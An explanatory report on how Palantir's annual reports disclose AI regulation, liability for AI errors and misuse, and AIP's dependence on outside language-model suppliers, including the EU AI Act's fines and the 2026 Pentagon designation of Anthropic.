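# AI Regulation and Dependence on Outside Models in Palantir's Annual Reports

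## What is a risk factor, and why does AI appear among Palantir's?

Palantir Technologies is a US software company that sells data and artificial intelligence (AI) systems to governments and businesses. Because its shares trade on the Nasdaq stock exchange, it must file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Item 1A of that form describes risk factors, the things that make the investment risky, each under its own heading. Palantir's recent risk factors include AI laws, liability for AI errors, and reliance on technology that other companies own. Its AI product uses large language models (LLMs) built by other firms. These are AI models trained on large amounts of text that can write, answer questions and operate software tools.

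A 10-K also contains a description of the business, management's discussion of the year and the audited accounts. Palantir filed its 10-K for the year ended 31 December 2025 (the FY2025 report) on 17 February 2026, and its 10-K for 2024 (the FY2024 report) a year earlier. In the FY2025 report, Item 1A alone fills about 50 pages.

### What the SEC requires

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's code for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, governs risk factors. FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* gives the full text. A company must discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky, put each under a heading that describes it, and explain concisely, in plain English, how it affects the company. Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important.

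Item 105 discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. A company that includes them anyway must put them at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must include a bulleted summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report.

The rule doesn't require companies to give a probability or dollar figure for each risk. A company may list a risk because it considers it material or because it thinks it prudent to mention, and readers often can't tell which.

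Between annual reports, the company updates the list in Form 10-Q, a shorter report it files after each of the first three quarters. The legal guide Lexis Practice Advisor explains that a 10-Q must disclose material changes in the risk factors but need not repeat unchanged ones. If the company files a 10-Q with no new risk factors, it is in effect stating that the list in its last 10-K still holds.

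### Why the lists are so long

The risk factors run to 50 pages in large part because they help a company defend itself against lawsuits, as well as meet the requirements of Item 105. When a company misses a forecast and its share price falls, shareholders may sue, alleging that the forecast misled them. Under the safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the company can escape liability in a private suit for a forward-looking statement if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings about what could make the results differ. Risk factors supply these warnings, which also support a similar defence that judges had developed before the Act, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine.

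Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025 opens with a note that lists the subjects of its forward-looking statements, including AI as a market and the effects of AI law, and refers readers to the risk factors. If Palantir's managers predict that AI products will raise revenue and sales then disappoint, the company can point in its defence to its warning that customers may not want those products. Adding a warning takes only a paragraph, and omitting one may weaken or remove that defence, so the company has an incentive to keep adding them.

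The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has complained about how long risk factor sections have become. He was a commissioner in 2005, when the SEC extended risk factors from share prospectuses to annual and quarterly reports. In a speech on the day Palantir filed its FY2025 report, he recalled that the commissioners expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night" (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*). The SEC tried to shorten the sections in 2020 by requiring a summary for any that ran over 15 pages. Many companies kept the long version and put a summary before it, and at many large companies the section grew. Palantir's report also has both, with a bulleted summary on pages 12 and 13 followed by the full passages.

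Atkins suggested two remedies. One is a standard list of risks common to most companies, published outside the annual report, that each company could refer to. The other is a new safe harbor for companies that don't discuss the effects of widely publicised events likely to affect most businesses. Atkins's examples of common risks include new US laws and regulations, so a standard list could cover some of Palantir's warnings about AI law. But a company that sells AI would still have good reason to list AI laws as a risk specific to its business.

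Neither idea appears to have become a rule by early December 2026, and Item 105 seems not to have been amended that year. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asked for comments on the wider regulation by 13 April. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on 13 November, would amend six items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 105. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that those changes are not final and that the existing requirements remain in effect.

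RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) describes a May proposal that would let companies replace their three quarterly 10-Qs with a single half-year report on a new Form 10-S. A company that did so would have fewer scheduled occasions to correct an outdated risk factor.

### When the risk has already happened

The safe harbor protects predictions, but it gives much less protection to misleading statements about the present, which a risk factor can contain. If a company writes that a breach "could" harm its business when it knows that a serious breach happened last month, the sentence is literally true but misleads investors. Misleading risk factors have led to both SEC enforcement and private lawsuits, as Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) notes.

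In the leading example, Google's staff found in 2018 that a flaw in the company's social network, Google+, had left private profile data open to outside developers for about three years. Google's parent, Alphabet, had warned in its 10-K for 2017 that security failures could damage the business. Its next two 10-Qs reported no material changes to the risk factors, and the public learned of the flaw only when the *Wall Street Journal* revealed it that October.

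Shareholders sued Alphabet, and in *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states let the core of the case proceed. The judges held that a warning about what might happen can mislead a reasonable investor if it does not indicate that the event may already have occurred. They did not decide whether Alphabet had committed fraud, and the company settled in 2024 for $350 million.

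Companies reply, and some courts agree, that risk factors concern the future, so no sensible investor reads them as a record of the past. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar case against Facebook but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Some drafting advice from early 2026, which builds on the companies' argument, is to open Item 1A with a statement that any past events mentioned are examples and not a complete list.

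Palantir usually discloses that a risk has already occurred through its choice of verbs. It writes that it has "experienced, and may in the future experience", disruptions and outages in its computing infrastructure, so investors can tell that some have occurred. Other passages use only "may" or "could", which leaves open whether anything has happened.

### Palantir's business

Palantir started in 2003 with software for US intelligence agencies working on counterterrorism, and later began selling to companies with similar data problems. It reported $4.5 billion of revenue for 2025, 74% of it from the United States. Government customers accounted for 54% of revenue and commercial customers for the rest, so rules on what software a government may buy or run affect more than half of Palantir's revenue. The company had 954 customers at the end of the year, a small number for that much revenue.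 The largest twenty brought in an average of $93.9 million each, together about two-fifths of the total.

Palantir sells four main platforms. Gotham combines data from sensors and other sources so that defence and intelligence staff can plan and run operations. Foundry is a central system where an organisation can connect and analyse its data and build applications that use it. Apollo updates and manages software in the cloud, on a customer's own premises or in the field. The Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which Palantir began deploying in 2023, connects LLMs to a customer's data and operations.

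In the FY2025 report Palantir describes AIP's components without tracing a request through them. Take a supply-chain manager at a manufacturer who wants to know which customer orders a late shipment will delay. Going by the description, the request would run roughly like this:

1. The manager types the question into an application on AIP.
2. Palantir's access controls determine which data the request may reach. A customer can set them by a user's role, by the purpose of the work and by time, so the request should not draw on records that the manager has no right to see.
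3. AIP collects the relevant records through the Ontology, Palantir's map of an organisation's data, its decision rules and the actions its staff can take. The map ties rows in separate databases to the things they describe: this shipment, the parts in it, the factory that needs them, the orders that factory is filling. AIP converts the records into a form that an LLM can process.
4. AIP passes the question and the records to an LLM. It can also make tools available, such as a search of stock in other warehouses. The LLM produces an answer or a request to use a tool, and in the latter case AIP runs the tool and returns the result to the LLM.
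5. The output comes back through AIP to the manager, perhaps as a list of late orders with a proposal to move stock from another site.
6. If the customer has set a review checkpoint, a person approves or rejects the proposal. After approval, the action goes ahead in the customer's own systems, and an audit log records what happened.

Step 4 uses another firm's model. The surrounding software is Palantir's and the data is the customer's, but the LLM interprets the question and composes the answer. AIP gives access to commercial, open-source and self-hosted LLMs. A model supplier is a firm, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose LLMs people use through another company's product.

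### Where AI appears in the FY2025 report

Palantir calls AI "a significant and growing element of our business", which is reason enough under Item 105 to list AI's risks. Palantir also makes forward-looking statements about AI, and these need accompanying warnings. It discusses the risks in one risk factor about AI itself and in others about new technology, law, or products and services that it gets from outside. The EU AI Act in the table, which Palantir abbreviates to "EU AIA", is the European Union's 2024 regulation of AI by level of risk.

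| Passage | Pages | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Business section | 4–11 | The four platforms, AIP's connection to outside LLMs, and tools for testing and governing AI |
| Risk factor on new technologies | 18–19 | Whether AI products will attract customers and earn a return; rivals that adopt AI faster |
| Risk factor on compatibility with third-party products | 25 | Outside companies that stop supporting Palantir's platforms |
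| Risk factor on AI | 33–34 | Flawed models and data, false output from third-party AI, legal liability, energy supply, cyberattacks |
| Risk factor on computing infrastructure | 34–35 | Failures, price rises and contract terminations at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and other providers |
| Risk factor on third-party licences | 38 | Loss of licensed technology, or worse terms for it |
| Risk factor on privacy, data protection and related laws | 39–41 | The EU AI Act and its maximum penalties, alongside European and US data laws |
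| Risk factor on compliance with laws and contracts | 43 | The EU AI Act again, AI laws in US states, and voluntary commitments on AI |

Shorter mentions appear elsewhere in Item 1A. Page 41 lists foreign AI laws among the risks of operating abroad, and page 48 lists new rules on federal agencies' use of AI among the things that could reduce government sales.

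## What do the reports say about AI law and about liability for errors and misuse?

In the FY2025 report, Palantir warns that AI laws could raise its costs, restrict its products and expose it to fines, and that faulty AI output could lead to legal claims. The only figure it gives for these risks is the maximum fine under the EU AI Act. Its liability warnings are spread across several risk factors, most of which concern software in general.

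### What is new in the FY2025 report

The FY2025 report adds legal developments that occurred after Palantir filed the FY2024 report on 18 February 2025. On page 40, it mentions the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package would delay parts of the EU AI Act, and the report mentions these delays on page 43. It also refers to Texas's AI law, which the governor signed in June 2025, and to rules on automated decisions that California's privacy regulator finished in September 2025.

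The EU AI Act and the Colorado and Utah laws date from 2024, so Palantir could have covered them a year earlier. The AI risk factor goes back to at least 2021, before AIP existed. Dates can't show what Palantir cut or how it reworded older sentences.

The full list of risk factors was already long in Palantir's *Form 10-Q* (2024) for the quarter ending in September, running from page 39 to page 89.

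### The EU AI Act: which fine for which breach?

The Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots. Palantir says the Act "will likely impose onerous obligations" on the development, sale and use of AI.

On page 40, Palantir warns that non-compliance may bring penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 99, this top rate applies only to the practices the Act bans, and the maximum fines for other breaches are less than half as large. The table's last column applies each percentage to Palantir's 2025 revenue of $4.475 billion.

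| Breach | Maximum fine (the higher of the two) | Percentage applied to 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging in a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover | About $313 million |
| Failing in the duties of a provider or deployer, or in the disclosure duties | €15 million or 3% | About $134 million |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | About $45 million |

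In the same sentence, Palantir notes that the highest fines under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, are for "the most serious infringements". It adds no such limit for the AI Act, so a reader could take 7% as the maximum fine for any breach.

The $313 million is a maximum, and an actual fine could be lower because authorities must weigh the gravity and length of the breach, the number of people affected, whether the company acted intentionally and what it did to reduce the harm. The maximum also rises with sales. On 2024 revenue of about $2.87 billion, it would have been $201 million, more than two-fifths of the $467.9 million net income for that year in TradingView's *Palantir Technologies Inc. SEC 10-K Report*. A maximum fine would have been material, even if unlikely.

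The bans most relevant to Palantir concern policing. The Act prohibits using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime. It also prohibits building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. Palantir describes its platforms as the central analytics system of a major police agency in northern Europe. Nothing in the FY2025 report suggests that this agency, or any other customer, uses the platforms for a banned practice.

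### Who and what the Act covers

Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. A European army that uses Gotham only to plan operations would fall outside the Act. The Act would still cover a police force, because law enforcement is a separate category, and it would also cover a health service or a border agency. If an army's system is later used for police work, the Act applies to that use.

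Palantir does not mention this exclusion in its risk factors. Many of its government customers work in defence, so the omission makes the Act seem to cover more of Palantir's business than it does.

The duties also depend on a company's role. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, design it for human oversight and, before sale, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A "deployer", which uses the system in its work, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs.

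AIP makes these roles hard to assign. Suppose a bank uses it to assess whether people can repay a loan, which is a high-risk use. If Palantir sold the finished application under its own name, it would probably be the provider. If the bank built the application itself on general-purpose tools, the bank might be both provider and deployer. Palantir would then be a supplier of components and would have to give the bank the information and technical help it needs to comply. The firm that made the LLM has separate duties.

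"Onerous" is a fair word for the duties of a high-risk provider. But Palantir does not indicate which role it expects to have or how many of its customers' applications are high-risk, so investors can't tell from the FY2025 report how often it will have those duties.

### When do the duties start?

Palantir writes on page 40 that the Act "entered into force in August 2024" and continues to phase in, but on page 43 it describes what the Act will do "when effective", as though none of it applied yet.

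Page 40 is right. The bans, which carry the Act's largest fines, had applied since 2 February 2025, a year before Palantir filed, and the rules on fines had applied since 2 August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, so the phrase "when effective" on page 43 is accurate only for them.

Under the original timetable, the duties for most high-risk uses were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices a year later. The Digital Omnibus would move the latest start dates to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The European Parliament and the member states appear to have provisionally agreed on those dates in May 2026. The postponement holds only if they formally adopted it before 2 August 2026.

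The delay would give Palantir and its customers more time, but it would not change the existing bans. Palantir presents the Omnibus mainly as a further uncertainty. It acknowledges that the package aims to streamline the rules but warns that the changes may create new challenges.

Palantir also treats the Act as a selling point in the report's Business section, where it offers tools for managing AI uses that help customers "better align their AI practices" with the Act's requirements. A law can both raise a company's costs and increase demand for its compliance tools. The risk factors discuss only the costs, and Palantir does not estimate either effect.

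### US states and the federal government

On page 43, Palantir names four states with AI laws. It describes Colorado's act as similar to the EU law in overseeing "high-risk" AI, and groups California, Utah and Texas as states with laws on private-sector AI. It names no statute in those three states and gives no start dates. The table lists the main laws that fit Palantir's description.

| Law | Main requirement | Status |
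|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Due to start on 30 June 2026 when Palantir filed; a narrower law appears to have replaced it in May 2026, with a start date of January 2027 |
| California, frontier AI law (2025) | Developers of the largest models must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
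| Utah, 2024 act | Businesses must disclose the use of generative AI in certain dealings with consumers | In force since May 2024, with later amendments |
| Texas, 2025 act | Bans AI built or used with intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or commit certain other harms | In force since 1 January 2026 |

California's frontier law applies mainly to firms that train very large models, so it affects Palantir's model suppliers more than Palantir. Colorado's original act could have applied directly to Palantir if the company counted as the developer of a system that a customer used for hiring or lending. If the act's replacement stands, Palantir's comparison with the EU law is out of date.

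On page 39, Palantir separately describes rules from California's privacy regulator that require some businesses to assess risks and give consumers rights over automated decisions. The deadlines run from January 2026 to April 2030.

Palantir says some governments have encouraged companies to sign commitments on AI risk, "some of which we have signed", but it doesn't identify them. In September 2023, it and seven other companies joined a set of commitments organised by the Biden White House. The signatories promised to test their systems before release, protect unreleased models from theft, share information about risks and help users recognise AI-generated content. The commitments themselves carry no penalties, but a company that breaks a public promise may face a claim that it deceived customers. Palantir also warns of the burden "when" such commitments are adopted, without distinguishing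 those it has already signed from future ones.

**Federal agencies.** Rules on how the government buys and uses AI could matter more to Palantir than any state law, because it sells to the government. Palantir covers these rules in part of one bullet point on page 48. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and provide for human oversight. In a companion memo on purchasing, it told them to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent. Both memos largely exclude national security systems. In December 2025 the office added requirements that LLMs give truthful answers and avoid ideological bias. An agency that buys AIP could pass those requirements on to Palantir, even though another firm built the LLM.

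**Federal efforts to override state laws.** On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws. He criticised Colorado's act by name in the order. Palantir's FY2025 report, filed about two months later, doesn't mention these efforts in its risk factors.

On page 43, Palantir tells investors that Europe may soften its rules, but not that the federal government was trying to remove Colorado's. The omission could be innocent, since an executive order can't repeal a state law, and risk factors exist to describe harm, while weaker state laws would probably help Palantir. But the EU's delays would also help Palantir, and it does mention those.

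### From a false answer to a legal claim

In its AI risk factor, Palantir first warns that algorithms may be flawed, that data may be insufficient, poor or biased, or raise copyright problems, and that engineers and users may handle data badly. It attributes "hallucinatory" inferences, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, to "third-party AI capabilities" that customers can connect to its platforms. Palantir says inaccurate recommendations could damage its reputation and competitive position and lead to legal liability.

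The passage doesn't explain how such a claim would work or who would pay. Palantir covers those matters in other risk factors, which apply to its software in general.

Suppose AIP proposes that the manufacturer with the late shipment from the earlier example move parts from another warehouse, but the LLM has hallucinated the stock there. The manager approves the move, and the factory stops for two days. The manufacturer then owes its own customer a penalty and asks Palantir to pay.

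The manufacturer would have to show what went wrong. The LLM may have made up the figure, the warehouse's records may have been out of date, or the manufacturer's staff may have connected the wrong database. Palantir acknowledges that the source of a problem can be hard to identify, and that it may be blamed for a failure in someone else's system. Palantir could also argue that the manager, not the software, made the decision.

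The contract would then limit what the manufacturer could recover. Palantir generally warrants that its products will perform as promised, and it must correct any that don't. If it can't, the customer may seek a refund, usually for the unused part of the contract. Some customers can also recover part of a monthly fee when the service falls below an agreed level. None of these remedies depends on the size of the customer's loss. Palantir does not disclose whether the warranty covers a false answer from an LLM.

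If the factory's losses exceeded those amounts, the manufacturer could sue for damages. Palantir's standard terms limit its liability for such claims, but it warns that the limits differ between contracts, may sometimes be unenforceable and may not protect it fully. Large customers, on which Palantir relies heavily, can often negotiate their own terms.

Palantir could also have to pay through indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses. It generally indemnifies its customers against certain claims by outsiders, including claims over intellectual property, harm that Palantir causes to people or property, and other liabilities arising from its platforms. If a hospital relied on false output and injured a patient, the patient might sue the hospital, which might then ask Palantir to pay. The same could happen if a copyright owner sued a customer over text from an LLM.

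Palantir has insurance against some of these claims. It warns that the coverage may be too small, that insurers may raise prices or refuse a claim, and that defending against even a failed lawsuit costs money. It gives no policy limits and does not say whether its policies exclude AI errors.

Palantir might also try to recover its losses from the firm that built the LLM. On page 34, Palantir warns that cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft try to limit their own liability, which could leave Palantir to bear a customer's loss. It gives no such warning about model suppliers, even though it attributes hallucinations to outside AI. If the suppliers' contracts contain similar limits, Palantir could have to compensate a customer for an outside model's error and be unable to recover the money from the supplier.

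The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which Palantir doesn't mention, could also weaken the company's contractual protection. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets injured people claim from a product's maker without proving negligence, and a contract can't remove that right. It would help the patient in the hospital example but not the manufacturer, because it doesn't cover a business's commercial losses.

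### Misuse

A false answer can harm a customer who uses the software properly. Misuse can cause harm even when the software works as designed, for example when an official uses it to search for a former partner's address.

Palantir acknowledges the risk of misuse most directly on page 22, where it writes that customers, their employees or outsiders may intentionally misuse or abuse its platforms. On page 19 it warns that it can't guarantee that customers will use them in line with its values. It adds on page 32 that improper use becomes more likely as more customers join its cloud service, and on page 37 it mentions misuse that leads to a security breach. These warnings appear in risk factors about complex installations, brand, cybersecurity and software defects.

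The AI risk factor contains no comparable sentence. The closest passage mentions "inappropriate or controversial data practices" by users, and controls that customers may fail to apply properly. Palantir also warns that it could suffer if it offers AI that is controversial because of its effects on fundamental rights, privacy or employment.

A government agency may use software lawfully and as the contract intends, so that the use is not misuse, while critics still believe that it violates human rights. In the *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026), dated 4 February, the New York City Comptroller asked the board's independent members to commission an outside review of Palantir's work with the Department of Homeland Security, including the immigration enforcement agency ICE. In its risk factor on publicity, Palantir reports that its government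 work has already led to public criticism and questions from investors. The risk factor doesn't name ICE or the letter, although the letter preceded the filing by 13 days.

Palantir arguably has reason to keep its misuse warnings general. People could misuse Gotham long before it had an LLM, and a warning about all the platforms also covers AIP. Repeating the warning under every product would lengthen a section that the SEC already considers too long. Including it once may be enough for Palantir's legal defence.

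But the arrangement also weakens the warning. Misuse has no heading of its own and doesn't appear in the summary at the front of the risk factors. None of the passages explains how AI might change the danger, although AIP can give LLM-driven agents tools to act in a customer's systems. A person who once had to search records one at a time might instruct an agent to search thousands. Palantir's audit logs and access controls could help catch this, but the customer has to set them up and someone has to check them. The general wording covers the risk legally, but investors learn little from it about misuse of AIP. One sentence about such misuse in the AI risk factor would inform them better than another general warning.

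## How much does AIP depend on other firms' models, and do the reports say so?

AIP relies on other firms for nearly all its LLMs. According to The Information's *Palantir's Rocket Ship Growth* (2026), Palantir doesn't develop its own LLMs and sells software that works on top of other companies' AI. This creates model dependence, meaning that AIP is exposed to changes in the price, terms, quality and availability of LLMs that Palantir doesn't own.

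Palantir discloses the dependence in the FY2025 report, but only in general terms. It names neither OpenAI nor Anthropic in the Business section or on pages 12 to 38, which contain the risk factors on AI, cloud computing and licences.

### What Palantir tells investors

On page 4, Palantir describes the LLMs that AIP connects to as "third-party-provided". According to its report for 2023, Palantir already offered the same mix of commercial, open-source and self-hosted models.

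The types carry different risks. The supplier of a commercial model usually runs it on its own computers or a cloud provider's and can raise the price or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-source model and keep running that version, whatever its developer does later. Self-hosting puts a model on computers that Palantir or the customer controls. In these passages, Palantir doesn't disclose how much of AIP's work each type handles, so investors can't tell how much the loss of a commercial supplier would hurt.

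The AI risk factor doesn't mention losing access to outside models. The closest warning is in the broader risk factor on licences (page 38), where Palantir says that outside firms may end or decline to renew their licences, for instance over security failures or "reputational concerns". Palantir might then have to withdraw features or delay releases until it found a substitute, and its platforms could stop working or perform much worse. This description is broad enough to cover LLMs, along with other products such as mapping tools and databases.

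On page 25, Palantir warns that a company whose products work with its platforms could develop competing software and then stop supporting those platforms. This would cover a model supplier that became a rival. On page 38, it warns that open-source software usually comes without warranties, support or indemnities, and that its developers may stop maintaining it. A customer that switches from a commercial model to an open one may therefore replace the first risk with these.

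Palantir is much more specific about cloud computing. On pages 34 and 35 it names Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, and warns that such providers could raise prices, end their contracts, change their terms or favour its competitors. In the note to its accounts in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, Palantir also discloses that it must spend at least $1.95 billion under one cloud agreement over ten years to September 2033. The minimum for the contract year that began in October 2025 was $170.2 million, and Palantir had spent $79.2 million of it by the end of December.

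The difference may have an innocent explanation. A ten-year minimum is a fixed obligation that belongs in the accounts, while a company that pays for LLMs as it uses them may have no such obligation. The cloud passage also covers some of the model risk, because AIP gets many of its LLMs through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. But it doesn't cover the risk that a model becomes unavailable while the cloud hosting it keeps working.

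### Which models does AIP offer?

Palantir's product documentation gives far more detail about outside models than its annual report does. In November 2026, Palantir's *Supported LLMs* listed models from more than eight developers. The table shows the main model families and the companies that run them for AIP.

| Models | Developer | Who runs them for AIP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
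| GPT | OpenAI | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon; Palantir hosts two open models |
| Gemini | Google | Google |
| Grok | xAI | xAI; Amazon for one model |
| Llama | Meta | Amazon, Palantir |
| Gemma | Google | Amazon, Palantir |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | Amazon, Palantir |
| DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, GLM | Chinese companies | Amazon; the US hosting firm Fireworks for all but Qwen |

The list includes 14 versions of Claude. Having several routes to the same model helps if one cloud fails, but all of them close if the developer withdraws the model or a government bans it.

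A customer's administrator uses a settings tool called Control Panel to choose which model families staff can use. The available options depend on the customer's contract terms and location. For example, a customer that requires its data to stay in the EU can use only models that run there. When a model is due for retirement, Palantir gives customers a deadline for moving and recommends a replacement. Customers can also connect their own model or their own account with a supplier.

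If the manufacturer with the late shipment replaced the LLM, its data, access rules and audit log could stay as they were, because they are part of AIP and not the model. But its engineers would still have to check that the new model interpreted the manager's question correctly, called the right tools and returned its answer in a form the application could use. AIP includes features for this kind of testing.

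The last check can fail. One version of Grok that Palantir offers through Amazon's government cloud can't produce output that follows a fixed, machine-readable template. If an application relied on such a template to create a stock transfer, the manufacturer would have to rewrite part of the application before using that version.

Programs that customers write themselves can raise a similar problem. According to Palantir's *LLM-provider compatible APIs*, AIP accepts requests in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and xAI's formats. Customers can therefore keep their existing tools, but a program written for Anthropic's format would probably need changes to use OpenAI's.

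### Access, price, quality and competition

Access can be limited even when nobody cuts it off. In mid-2026 a user on Palantir's community forum asked when GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 would reach AIP. By November AIP's model list included the first two but no version of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available line of models. Palantir gives no reason on the list. A customer therefore couldn't get Fable through AIP's standard selection, though a competitor could buy access directly from Anthropic.

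Price is harder to assess. If a supplier charges more, Palantir bears the increase when it has promised its customer a fixed price, and the customer bears it when using its own account with the supplier. Palantir warns in the licence passage that licensing costs could rise materially, but it doesn't separate LLMs from other technology.

Relying on suppliers also saves Palantir a great deal of money, because they pay to develop the models. The Information reported that in the first half of 2026, Palantir's operations generated $2.1 billion in cash, and it spent only $22 million on capital investment. A company that trained its own leading models would have to spend far more.

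AIP's quality can change without any decision by Palantir. A supplier may retire a model that a customer has tested thoroughly and offer a successor that is better on average but worse at that customer's task. The customer then has to repeat its tests, perhaps by a deadline that the supplier effectively sets.

In the FY2025 report, Palantir treats competition from its suppliers as a possibility, but its chief executive, Alex Karp, spoke of AI firms as rivals that August. He mocked unnamed Silicon Valley competitors that don't support the US military, according to Fortune's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp celebrates 93% revenue growth as stock soars* (2026). *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Declares War on AI Labs* (Evans, 2026) described Palantir as stepping up its attacks on AI labs. Some of those labs supply AIP's models, so the next annual report could reasonably include a more specific warning about competition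 from suppliers.

### What happened when the government cut off Anthropic?

Anthropic had become an important supplier for Palantir's most sensitive work. Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues report in *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* that Palantir's government customers used Claude to find patterns in large volumes of classified data. By early 2026 the arrangement was more than a year old.

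Anthropic then sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Trump administration refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts the use of a supplier's products in government work. The Information published the report by Holmes and colleagues on 3 March 2026, two weeks after Palantir filed its FY2025 report.

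Accounts of the designation's scope differed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Deemed a ‘National Security Threat’* (2026), published on 7 March, reported that the Pentagon and its contractors had to stop using Claude for defence work, while private customers could continue. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) described a broader ban on government contracts. The difference matters for Palantir because it also sells to civilian agencies.

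On 12 March, Karp told CNBC that Palantir's products "are integrated with Anthropic" and would probably be integrated with other LLMs in future. AIP already offered other suppliers' models, so he may have been referring to particular defence products, where Claude was harder to replace.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has since said that the Pentagon replaced the model without operational impact and that Palantir still works with Anthropic. AIP's November list includes 14 versions of Claude, which supports his statement about Anthropic. His statement about the replacement is a seller's account of its own product, and it could be true even if the replacement took a lot of engineering work.

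In the quarter from April to June, Palantir's revenue rose 93% from a year earlier to $1.94 billion, and its US government revenue rose about 90%, according to the earnings call in StatementDog's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). These figures make a large loss of business unlikely, but a smaller one might not show yet because Palantir spreads much of its revenue over the life of each contract. The figures also don't show what the replacement cost.

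Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

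The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Other suppliers of commercial models have a similar ability, so a government could in principle make the same argument against them. The argument would apply less easily to an open model that Palantir runs on its own computers.

The passages on model dependence in the FY2025 report don't quite describe these events. Palantir warns that a supplier might end a licence or stop supporting its platforms, but here the supplier was willing to continue and the customer refused to let Palantir use the supplier's product. The closest warning is in the passage about cloud providers, which Palantir says might "fall out of favor with our customers".

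### Should Palantir have updated its risk factors?

Palantir filed its 10-Q for the first quarter on 5 May 2026, about two months after the designation. This was its first scheduled chance to report any material change in its risk factors.

Palantir would have had a fair argument for leaving them unchanged, because the licence passage already covered the loss of outside technology, AIP offered substitutes, and sales were growing quickly. If the Pentagon replaced Claude as smoothly as Sankar says, the event may not have been material.

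The argument for an update is that the company faced a new kind of risk. Investors who read the FY2025 report would have learned that a supplier might withdraw, but not that the US government, the largest buyer of defence software in Palantir's home market, might ban one. The old wording also presented the loss of a supplier's technology as a possibility, when it had already happened for defence work. A sentence about government restrictions on model suppliers, in either the AI passage or the licence passage, would have fixed both problems. Investors can check whether Palantir has added one by comparing the 2026 10-Qs with pages 33, 34 and 38 of the FY2025 report.

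### Are the models interchangeable?

Palantir calls AIP "model-agnostic", and its managers said on the August earnings call that the product already lets customers switch models and avoid being tied to one supplier. They also described helping customers build their own benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models on their own work. A customer with a good benchmark can quickly find out whether a cheaper or safer model would do.

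The company has turned this argument into a sales pitch called Sovereign AI, promising customers control over their data and models. CX Today's *Palantir Says Sovereign AI Demand Is Climbing as Enterprises Fear Lock-In* describes a "Sovereignty Bootcamp" for executives from existing and prospective customers. According to Karp, the executives wanted advice on using both closed models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Fear of depending on AI labs may be helping Palantir's sales, although a customer that builds its operations around AIP comes to depend on Palantir instead.

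The models AIP uses seem hardest to replace in classified work. 24/7 Wall St. noted that AIP supports several LLMs but described Claude as "deeply embedded" in classified workflows. Staff may have spent months adjusting instructions and tools to suit one model, and any replacement needs security approval. There are also fewer models to choose from. AIP's public list covers government systems only up to Impact Level 5, a Defense Department security level for sensitive but unclassified data, so investors can learn little from its long list of commercial models about the substitutes on secret networks.

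Some substitutes carry their own political risks. AIP offers several Chinese-built models, although Palantir says in its risk factors that it won't work with the Chinese Communist Party or host its platforms in China. Running a downloaded model on American computers doesn't break either promise, but a government that banned an American supplier because it could influence its models might well object to a Chinese supplier.

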